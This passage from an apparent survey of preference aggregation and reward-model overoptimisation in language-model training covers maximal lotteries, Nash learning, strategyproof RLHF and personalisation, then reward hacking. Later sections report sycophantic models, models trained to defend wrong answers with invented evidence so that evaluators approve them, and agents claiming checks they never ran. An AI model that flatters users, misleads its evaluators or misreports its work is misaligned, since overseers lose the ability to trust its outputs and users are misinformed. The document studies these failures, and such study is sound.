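$$\sum_{y,z} p(y)\,q(z)\,M(y,z)\;\ge\;0 \quad\text{for every lottery } q$$

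Here M(y, z) is the margin in the table, p is the maximal lottery and q is any challenger. If one response beats each of the others by a majority, the maximal lottery always picks it. In the example with five people, the fitted scores put red first although three of the five preferred blue. The maximal lottery picks blue, whether or not green is included.

*Nash learning from human feedback* applies the same idea to whole policies. It looks for

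$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a random person prefers a response from π to one from π′. In practice, developers approach this by training a policy against versions of itself. They need a model that predicts choices between pairs, because separate scores for each response would rule out circles.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this with a small model, Gemma 2 2B, and 2,048 simulated choices among colours. When the preferences formed a circle, self-play training led the model to name each colour about a third of the time, while ordinary RLHF led it to name green every time. With the five people's preferences, self-play led to blue whether or not green was an option, while RLHF led to blue when green was not an option and red when it was. The experiment shows that training can reach the theoretical result for one-word answers, but it doesn't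 show whether training does so for long responses.

Nash learning also has the advantage of an optimal distortion guarantee, but it may improve on RLHF by less than the results of Gölz and colleagues suggest. Brodkey and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Oko and colleagues for a modified form of RLHF that cuts off extreme scores. If the compared responses come from the starting policy, this method's worst-case distortion grows with the consistency of people's choices at the same rate as Nash learning's, apart from a constant factor.

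The lotteries can behave strangely. Suppose red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by 60 to 40, and then some people change their minds so that red beats blue by 70 to 30. No colour has gained on red, yet its probability falls from 33% to 25% while green's rises to 50%. Green benefits because blue, the only colour that beats it, now loses to red by more. Exact copies of a response don't affect the lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however close they are to the original.

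Users may mind the unpredictability more. Nobody is harmed if an assistant names a different colour each time. But if it answers requests for religious satire by lottery, it will help one user and refuse another who made the same request, and it can't give either a reason for the difference. In the lottery's defence, language models already choose their words partly at random, and a maximal lottery only mixes responses when none beats all the others. When majority preferences form a circle, any fixed answer would also leave a majority preferring some alternative. These are good arguments for a lottery over colours, but weak ones where users are entitled to equal treatment.

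### Matching the share of people

Neither RLHF nor Nash learning produces responses in proportion to how many people prefer them. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, and nothing limits how far the policy can drift from its starting model, both methods train the policy to produce that response every time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead aims for a policy that produces each response about as often as people rank it first.

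The simplest way to do this would be to draw a person at random and give their favourite response. Pairwise comparisons don't reveal favourites, but they do limit how common each favourite can be. Anyone who ranks a response first also prefers it to its toughest rival, so the share of people who rank response i first can't exceed

$$u_i=\min_{j\neq i}P(i\succ j)$$

Kim and colleagues calculate each response's probability by dividing that response's limit by the sum of all the limits. In the example of the three responses about regaining enthusiasm for a career, 60% prefer B to A, 65% prefer B to C, and 80% prefer A to C.

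| Response | Toughest rival | Largest possible share of first choices | Probability under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the short list | B | 40% | 33% |
| B, the detailed list | A | 60% | 50% |
| C, a career coach | A | 20% | 17% |

The limits add up to 120%, so each response is guaranteed to appear at least 1/1.2, or 83%, as often as people rank it first. But the same comparisons could come from a population in which nobody ranks C first, and the rule would still produce C one time in six. With only two responses, each appears exactly as often as people rank it first.

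Proportionality also conflicts with always choosing the response that most people prefer. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both guarantee every response a probability of at least some fraction of its supporters' share of the population and always choose the Condorcet winner, the response that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes. They tested the methods on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films.

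| Method | How often people preferred its film to a random one | Lowest ratio of a film's probability to its share of first choices |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional rule | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |

An adjustable version lets the developer choose how to balance the two aims. In a test on a language model with simulated evaluators, the trade-off was clear for a question about favourite colours but less clear for ordinary prompts, where the researchers used another model to classify which group each response suited.

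The proportional rule suits film recommendations, where a varied list is useful, but it is a poor rule for harmful requests. If 3% of people want the assistant to explain how to poison someone, an assistant following the rule would explain it 3% of the time. Minority parties in a parliament also get seats in proportion to their votes, but they have to persuade other members before they can pass a law.

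### A set of reward models that disagree as people do

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) replaces the single reward model with a set of them. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the share of reward models that score the first one higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. The developer needs to know only what share of annotators prefer each response in a pair, not who the annotators are or which groups they belong to.

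Three reward models are enough to reproduce the majority preferences of Ana, Bob and Carla. The first ranks the colours red, blue, green; the second green, red, blue; and the third blue, green, red. Each model is consistent, and for each pair of colours, two of the three match the majority. Together they reproduce the cycle of red over blue, blue over green and green over red, which no single model can represent.

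Shapira and colleagues summarise proofs that a small set of reward models can be approximately calibrated and that the developer can remove extreme models without losing this property. The developer then trains a separate policy on each reward model. The system can pick one of the policies at random for each request, or show the user several responses side by side. Showing several lets the user see disagreement that a random choice would hide, but gives them more to read. In either case, the developer has to train and maintain several policies.

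Calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee that any reward model matches a real person's preferences. Suppose half of a population ranks the colours red, green, blue and the other half ranks them blue, green, red, so the population splits evenly on every pair. A set with one model that ranks them red, blue, green and another that ranks them green, blue, red also splits evenly on every pair, so it is perfectly calibrated. But the policy that follows the second model would answer "green", which is nobody's favourite.

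### Different responses for different groups

A system that knows something about its users can vary the lottery from user to user. Suppose half of users get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from response B, and the other half get the reverse. Using the same lottery between A and B for everyone yields an average utility of 0.5, but a system that can tell the two groups apart can give each user the response they prefer and raise the average to 1.

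With separate groups, a developer can simply run Nash learning on each. Real groups overlap, since one user may be over 60, a parent and a nurse. Treating every combination as its own group would mean up to 1,024 separate problems for ten groups, with little data for most of them. Brodkey and colleagues propose an algorithm called *Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback* (GLHF) that avoids this. It keeps a lottery and a weight for each group, and serves a user a weighted mixture of the lotteries for the groups that user belongs to. For each new user in training, it

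1. draws one response from the user's current mixture and another at random,
2. asks the user to choose between them,
3. shifts the lotteries of all the user's groups towards the chosen response, and
4. raises the weight of any group whose own lottery seems to do better than the mixture.

The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds of training. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, no fixed lottery is much more popular within any of the listed groups than the responses GLHF gives that group. If users choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, every group's distortion then approaches the optimal bound, measured against the best fixed lottery for that group. Adding groups requires few extra comparisons, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. But for the same precision, a group with 1% of users needs about ten times as many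 comparisons in total as one with 10%.

The benefit depends on how well group membership predicts preferences. If a group's members all share a favourite response and the limit on drift allows the system to produce it every time, distortion approaches 1. If membership is unrelated to preferences, the worst case is no better than with one lottery for everyone.

The researchers tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They used six overlapping groups, one containing everyone and the others defined by characteristics such as age, coffee expertise and having children. In a second test, an AI model rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" under 16 personas. The table shows the average distortion for whichever group did worst.

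| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without group information | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally often, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, the worst-off group got roughly 93% of its best achievable utility with GLHF and 78% with Nash learning. But the worst-off group got 89% with an untrained lottery that served each coffee equally often, so most of the gap between the two methods comes from Nash learning favoring the majority at the expense of some groups. The untrained lottery did much worse with the six answers about the sky, partly because two of them were false.

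The ratings came from real drinkers, but the researchers simulated the comparisons, with one choice per person. The higher-rated coffee always won, and a coin toss settled ties. Real choices are less consistent. When the simulated drinkers chose a coffee worth 1 over one worth 0 only 62% or 73% of the time, a version of GLHF that compared random pairs did slightly worse than the untrained lottery. The researchers also chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at some of the data. The test is therefore good evidence that group information can help, but weak evidence of how much it would help a chatbot with real users.

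### What personalisation cannot settle

GLHF counts only the utility of the user who receives the response. The manager who wanted a legal way to avoid hiring women would get a more satisfying answer from a system that knew his views, and the applicants would be worse off. Better information about users makes this worse, because the system gets better at pleasing them at other people's expense.

Some decisions also have to be the same for everyone. Dina, Omar and Ruth can each get a different description of their weekend, but they can't take different trips and still travel together. The members of an online forum need one rule about which comments to remove. In such cases the developer still has to choose a way to combine people's preferences.

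Privacy also limits personalisation. GLHF requires information about a user's groups both in training and whenever it responds. An assistant can infer some of these groups from settings or stored conversations, but it may be wrong, and a student may not want to reveal their family's income to hear about the Pell Grant. Users who withhold this information get the response for a broader group, which may serve them less well. A developer could avoid this for the grant by having the assistant mention it to everyone in one line.

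Responses that match a user's views may serve that user poorly, even if the user is happy to share everything. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, and they cite calls to limit it. On a question of fact, such as whether a vaccine is safe, the system can adapt the explanation to the user but should not change the answer.

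### Exaggerated preferences

The methods above rely on truthful reports, so people who understand a method can gain by misreporting. If the travellers report utilities and the assistant averages them with equal weights, Dina can claim that the hike is worth 1 to her and the city trip 0. The hike then wins by 0.567 to 0.4. She gains 0.4 units of true utility, while Omar and Ruth lose a combined 0.5. Under maximin, she can get the hike with a smaller lie, by claiming that the city trip is worth 0.2 to her, which is then the lowest reported utility across both plans.

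Annotators who only make comparisons can exaggerate too. In the earlier example of the three travellers, the fitted scores would favour Dina's hike if she chose it 98% of the time instead of 88%. Nobody could tell from her record whether she was exaggerating or consistently reporting a sincere preference.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a training method *strategyproof* if no annotator can do better, on average, by misreporting. They prove that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor an existing method that maximises average utility is strategyproof. With the second method, a single dishonest annotator can in the worst case make the policy almost worthless to the group. In their proof, the annotator pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody, so the lie does the annotator no harm. For example, if a response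 that only this annotator likes uses bullet points, claiming a strong preference for bullet points will raise its score.

Strategyproof methods exist, but they can forgo much of the available utility. Suppose an assistant draws one of ten people at random and gives everyone that person's favourite response. Nobody has a reason to lie, since a person's report only matters if they are drawn. But suppose each person's favourite is worth 1 to them and nothing to the other nine, while a compromise is worth 0.9 to all ten. The draw never picks the compromise, so the average utility is 0.1 instead of 0.9.

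Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this kind of loss is unavoidable without further assumptions. With k annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility in the worst case, however much data it has. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof method without randomness must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. Both can miss a response that nearly everyone likes. Following a person drawn at random is a mixture of rules that each follow one person, so it can miss that response too.

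They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It models each annotator's preferences separately, as weights on known features of a response, such as detail or warmth. For each feature it takes the median weight instead of the average. Suppose five annotators' weights on detail are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. If the last annotator exaggerates enough to raise their fitted weight to 9, the average rises from 0.46 to 2.08, but the median stays at 0.4. The method also allows for estimation error by choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data.

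Leaving out logarithmic factors, an annotator's possible gain from lying is at most proportional to

$$\kappa\sqrt{d/n}$$

and the loss of average utility compared with the best policy is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{d/k}+\kappa^{*}k\sqrt{d/n}$$

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per annotator, and κ and κ* are larger when the comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. More comparisons reduce both the incentive to lie and the loss. More annotators shrink the first part of the loss but increase the second, so a developer who doubles the number of annotators needs four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second part from growing.

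These guarantees assume that a policy can adjust each feature independently. In real responses it can't, since a more detailed answer is usually longer too.

The proportional rule limits manipulation but doesn't eliminate it. If 30% of people share a favourite response, they can't raise its probability above 65%, whatever they report. In the film test, a group that misreported its preferences raised its favourite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and 0.09 under an intermediate version of the proportional rule.

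All of this evidence comes from proofs and simulations, not from observed cases of annotators misreporting their preferences. Paid contractors rarely have much to gain from a particular policy. The risk of misreporting is greater where voters care about the result and can organise, for example in a public consultation on political content. A median rule would protect such a consultation from a few extreme reports, but it would also ignore sincere strong feelings. The median user would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, so the rule would leave it out, no matter how much the students who need it would lose.

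## What happens when systems are selected for a high score

Even if every annotator is honest, a developer who picks the response or AI system with the highest score tends to pick one whose score is too high. If the developer selects strongly enough for the score, true quality can fall while the score keeps rising, which researchers call *overoptimisation*.

### Why the top scorer is usually overrated

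Suppose a policy writes 16 responses to a prompt, and the preference model's score for each one is its true quality plus a random error. The standard deviation is 1 for true quality and 0.5 for the error. On average, the highest of the 16 scores is 1.97 points above the mean, but the true quality of that response is 1.58 points above the mean. The remaining 0.39 points are error, because the response with the highest score usually has a positive error as well as high quality.

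Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, and we measure both from their averages, then

$$\text{expected quality}=\text{score}\times\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}$$

In the example, the fraction is 1/1.25, or 80%. Errors of this kind make the gain from selection smaller than it appears, but a higher score still means higher expected quality.

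Quality falls only if some responses have unusually large errors. Suppose one response in 100 contains an invented quotation, and the preference model scores such responses above all others. With best-of-16 sampling, a user sees an invented quotation 15% of the time. This rises to 63% with best-of-100 and 99% with best-of-500. Yet only 2% of random pairs include such a response, so testing the preference model on random pairs would barely reveal the problem.

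### The 2022 law

Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as selection gets stronger. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, from the InstructGPT project, in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then selected responses with a small model and measured their quality with the large one.

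For best-of-n sampling, the gain in true quality over the starting policy followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constant α is the initial rate of improvement, and β measures how quickly the reward model's errors eat into it. (This β is not the price of moving in the training objective.) The divergence depends only on the number of candidates:

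$$d^2=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the law gives these gains:

| Candidates, n | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.16 |
| About 200 billion | 5 | 2.50, the peak |
| About 7 × 10⁴³ | 10 | 0 |

Beyond d = 10, the selected response is worse than a random one. With these constants, nobody could draw enough candidates to reach even the peak, but quality peaks much sooner with a poorer reward model. If β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which takes only 148 candidates to reach.

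For reinforcement learning, the best-fitting formula was d(α − β log d), with its own values of α and β. Each update starts from the previous policy, so training can move much further from the initial policy than best-of-n sampling does. Reinforcement learning also needed more divergence for the same improvement, so the same d represents different amounts of selection in the two methods.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training comparisons led to better results, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger policy gained less from selection but did not overoptimise more.

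The experiment's main weakness is that its "true" scorer was itself a preference model. If the large and small models had both learned to reward long answers, the experiment would have counted length as quality.

### What newer experiments add

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of training data but did not find a clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that under simplified assumptions the gain is at most

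$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the limit on divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that could answer a given prompt. The smaller of K and the logarithm limits the gain. When the logarithm is smaller, the data set the limit, and selecting harder cannot raise it. More data raise this limit slowly. Even if p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%.

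The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true scorer. The peak gain rose roughly with the square root of log M, and this relationship explained 95% to 99% of the variation across their tests. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the results are stronger evidence for slow growth than for this exact formula. The tests also reranked a fixed set of responses rather than training a policy.

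Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports it in direct preference optimisation, even before the first pass through the training data is complete.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied LLM judges as training targets. They trained policies to write stories. Throughout training, a judge compared pairs of the policy's newest stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while others gave only the verdict. The researchers used a larger judge, which they had trained on Reddit votes for human-written stories, as the reference for quality.

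On a fixed set of stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often than verdict-only judges of the same size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached the higher peak rating. In one case, after the researchers raised a reasoning judge's accuracy from 60% to 83%, the policy trained on the improved judge's verdicts reached a reference rating of 803 and then fell to 501. At the same point in training, a policy trained with the original 60% judge had a rating of 542. On the Elo scale used in chess, a 302-point fall means that the reference would choose a story from the policy's best version over one from its final version about 85% of the time.

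This is good evidence that accuracy on fixed data doesn't guarantee a good training target, as Frick and colleagues had found for older reward models. It is weaker evidence that reasoning makes a judge worse to train with. The reference was a verdict-only model the researchers had trained the same way as the smaller verdict-only judges, so it may share some of their errors. A limited follow-up with a different reference was inconclusive.

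### Length and formatting

People often have good reason to prefer a longer response, since it may contain more useful detail, but a preference model that rewards length itself causes problems. Suppose that annotators compare two equally good responses, one twice as long as the other, and choose the longer one 60% of the time. The score gap is log 1.5, or about 0.41. If a policy initially produces the two equally often and is trained on this score with a penalty weight of 0.1 for moving away from the starting policy, it will end up producing the longer one 58 times as often as the shorter one.

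*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues. A language model trained to score highly on a reward model that had learned from Stack Exchange upvotes wrote longer answers of lower quality.

A policy can exploit headings and bullet points in the same way. Most of the LLM judges in Soumik's tests favoured them, so a policy that learned from those judges could raise its score by adding them without improving the answer.

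### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to endorse what a user believes or wants to hear when the facts or good judgement don't support it. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made this tendency noticeably stronger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

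OpenAI said in its first post about the episode, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training and had focused too much on short-term feedback. The explanation is plausible because a thumbs-up shows that a user liked a response soon after reading it, but not whether the advice turned out well. However, this is the company's account of its own mistake, not an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

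Two years earlier, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) had found an incentive for sycophancy in preference data. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic model based on these features correctly predicted 71.3% of the annotators' choices not used to fit it, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters.

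Agreement with the user was consistently among the features that best predicted which response annotators chose. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and annotators also favoured truthful responses.

Selecting for a high score had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's preference model for best-of-N sampling, the chosen responses were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to slant its feedback on a text towards the user's opinion of it.

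*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how selection for a high score can make a model agree with a user's false belief more often or less often. For a given prompt, idealised training increases agreement only if the average value of exp(r/β) is higher for responses that agree than for responses that correct the user. Here r is the score and β is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If the starting policy endorses the false belief in 20% of its responses, and agreeing responses always score 0.4 higher than correcting ones, training with β = 0.1 raises the share that agree to 93%. If the correcting responses always score 0.4 higher instead, the share falls below 1%.

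Shapira and colleagues tested which case is more common, using prompts in which a user states a false belief or challenges an answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N sampling increased agreement with the user's error as N grew, and on the others it reduced it.

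Agreement isn't always a fault, since users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore classified users' claims as well as the responses. An LLM judge rated each response on a seven-point scale for how agreeable it was. The researchers then checked whether people had chosen the more agreeable response.

| Dataset | Chosen response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Share choosing the more agreeable response, without ties |
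|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often appears where agreement is appropriate, which counts against the idea that annotators simply like flattery. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable response won more often than it lost in Chatbot Arena, by 23.4 percentage points, but lost slightly more often than it won in Community Alignment. Community Alignment samples annotators from five countries and was designed to capture diverse values, so the result may depend on both who the annotators are and what they are asked to judge.

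A small gap in the data can also have a large effect on a trained policy. In the example about length, training turned a 60% preference into a ratio of 58 to 1, and a 59% preference is nearly as large. Real training may amplify the preference less, because some agreeable responses are chosen for other qualities and the score gap varies from prompt to prompt.

Sycophancy also has sources other than preference data. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, without further training.

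### Convincing people without being right

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the "true" scorer could reveal the small reward model's errors. Wen and colleagues studied a harder case, in which training also misleads the people who check the results.

The researchers trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They scored the answers with two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of similar answers. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests, because people checking code in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

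The researchers then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training, giving the readers three minutes per question and the students ten minutes per program. Training barely changed how often the answers were correct.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
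|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

In the second row, readers choosing between two possible answers chose the wrong one 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random. The trained model had learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. The other model wrote programs that were harder to read and had fewer of the errors people usually look for, but still failed the full set of tests.

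Nobody had trained the models to deceive, so the result is more relevant to ordinary development than experiments that reward deception on purpose. But the study used only two 7-billion-parameter models, and readers given more than three minutes would probably have caught more errors. The finding needs independent replication with current models.

Newer systems do make claims that users can't easily check. Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 real sessions in which AI agents carried out tasks, and reported in October 2026 that even leading models sometimes claimed to have performed checks they had not. The finding shows that the problem exists in current systems, but not that training for approval caused it.

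### Choosing the luckiest leaderboard entry

A developer who privately tests many versions of a system on a leaderboard and releases the highest-rated one is applying best-of-N selection to whole systems. If it tests 27 equally good versions, their measured ratings will still differ by chance. When the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest rating will be about two standard errors too high on average.

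Arena used to publish a privately tested model's rating once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. After 2,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a rating's standard error is about 8 points, so the highest-scoring of the 27 would look about 16 points better than it is. The leader in Arena's November 2026 table was only 7 points ahead.

In 2025 a study called *The Leaderboard Illusion* criticised private testing on the site, then called Chatbot Arena. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the company that runs it disputed several of the study's claims:

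| Claim, as LMArena describes it | LMArena's reply |
|---|---|
| Private testing can raise a rating by more than 100 points | The figure comes from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of ratings, and the real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes |
| Large companies get preferential treatment | Any developer may test as many versions as the site has capacity for |
| Training on Arena data can improve performance by 112% | The researchers measured this on a fixed test of 500 prompts with an LLM judge, not with human votes |

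LMArena has an interest in the outcome, but arithmetic supports its reply on the first point. After 3,000 votes, a version's standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good versions would be overrated by about 14 points. Luck alone would add 100 points to the best of 27 only if each version's standard error were about 50 points, as expected after only 50 votes.

LMArena's reply about equal treatment is less convincing. It acknowledges that larger companies submit more models because they develop more, so they get more chances to pick a lucky result even when the same rule applies to everyone.

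Fresh votes reduce the error because they were not part of the selection. If the site adds 2,000 of them to the original 2,000, about half of the 16-point advantage remains, and the advantage keeps shrinking as more votes arrive. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the released model's rating "provisional" until the model had received another 2,000 votes after release.

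More votes can't correct the rating of a system that developers have tuned to voters' tastes. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Arena's leaderboard that differed from the one it released to the public. In a statement that the blogger Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 comparisons, added the public version to the leaderboard and changed its rules. The customised version may have been better at winning votes, but its rating was a poor guide to the model people could download.

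LMArena argues that any substantial gain from private testing must come from real improvement in the model. That is true if improvement means winning more votes from the site's users. A developer who selects the version with the most appealing formatting also gains votes, and the gain lasts as long as voters like the formatting.

### Matching remedies to failures

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Failure it leaves |
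|---|---|---|
| Limit on drift | The policy reaches responses for which the score is unreliable | Errors close to the starting policy |
| Ensemble of reward models | Mistakes that only one reward model makes | Mistakes that all of them learned from the labels |
| Style adjustment | A measured taste for length or formatting | Tastes that nobody has measured |
| Agreement penalty | A higher score for endorsing false beliefs | Agreement that the detector misses |
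| Fresh labels | Old comparisons that do not cover new responses, and lucky ratings | Errors that annotators do not notice |
| Explicit criteria | Qualities that people's choices miss | Badly chosen criteria |

Training normally includes a penalty to limit drift from the starting policy, but Gao and colleagues found that true quality at any given distance from that policy was the same with and without the penalty. The penalty therefore worked much like stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The rule from Aouad and colleagues gives a rough idea of when to stop. If 300 comparisons effectively bear on a prompt, K should be around log 300, or 5.7, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 800 responses.

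A developer can instead stop training when a separate measure of quality starts to fall. In the experiment by Raychev and colleagues, stopping at the peak would have avoided the policy's later loss of 302 points. The measure must be independent of the training score, which for stories or career advice usually means paying people to judge the latest responses.

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and can use their average or lowest score. If each of three models wrongly gives a high score to 1% of responses with invented quotations, and their errors are independent, all three will make this mistake on only one such response in a million. But their errors are rarely independent, because the models are usually trained on the same people's choices. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title includes the finding that ensembles "mitigate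 but do not eliminate reward hacking".

For a taste that all the models share, the developer has to adjust for the feature itself. Style adjustment adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\log\frac{P(A\succ B)}{P(B\succ A)}=r(A)-r(B)+\gamma\,\big(\ell(A)-\ell(B)\big)$$

Here ℓ is the length of a response, counted in doublings, and γ is the effect of length on people's choices. In the earlier example γ is 0.41, so the two equally good responses get the same r. Training a policy on r alone therefore doesn't reward it for choosing the longer one. The developer can add similar terms for headings and bullet points. But if longer responses in the data also tend to be more informative, γ will include some of the value of that information, and the adjusted score will undervalue detail.

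The penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose for sycophancy works in a similar way. They subtract just enough from the score of each response that agrees with a false belief to keep training from making agreement more common. In the example where training raised agreement from 20% to 93%, a penalty of 0.4 would bring it back to 20%. They have proved that the penalty achieves this with the smallest possible change to the trained policy, but they have not tested it in full training. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a penalty on agreement reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling. However, the policy may learn subtle forms of agreement if the detector misses them.

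As a simpler fix, Sharma and colleagues added an exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers, then scored the response with Claude 2's preference model. This consistently led to less sycophantic choices than the unmodified preference model. To measure how much room for improvement remained, they took each of the hardest misconceptions, drew 4,096 responses from a model instructed to be sycophantic, and picked the best one. With the unmodified preference model, about 75% of the chosen responses were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal scorer that always favours the truth.

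Collecting fresh labels during training covers the new kinds of responses that the policy starts to produce. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that Wolf and colleagues slowed overoptimisation by repeatedly retraining the reward model on updated human feedback, but each round improved performance by less than the last. Fresh labels would do little about the failure that Wen and colleagues found, because the evaluators would approve many of the convincing wrong answers again. To catch those errors, evaluators need more time, better tools or a check that doesn't depend on a person's impression, such as a program's full test suite.

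Explicit criteria can supply such a check, as Arena's factuality adjustment does for rankings. In training, the mix of votes and written criteria that improved the image generator FLUX.2-dev also moved another model, Ideogram 4, ahead of every publicly listed open-source model. Arena's announcement gives no result for votes alone, so it doesn't show how much the criteria contributed.

Grading criteria can also introduce the failure they are meant to prevent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an LLM judge turn values such as supportiveness and social harmony into grading instructions, then trained a small model on the judge's scores. After 1,000 steps, models trained with instructions that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than those trained with instructions that played them down. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed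 likely to increase inappropriate agreement. Randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others. A developer who adds "be supportive" to the grading criteria should therefore test whether the trained model still corrects users who are wrong.
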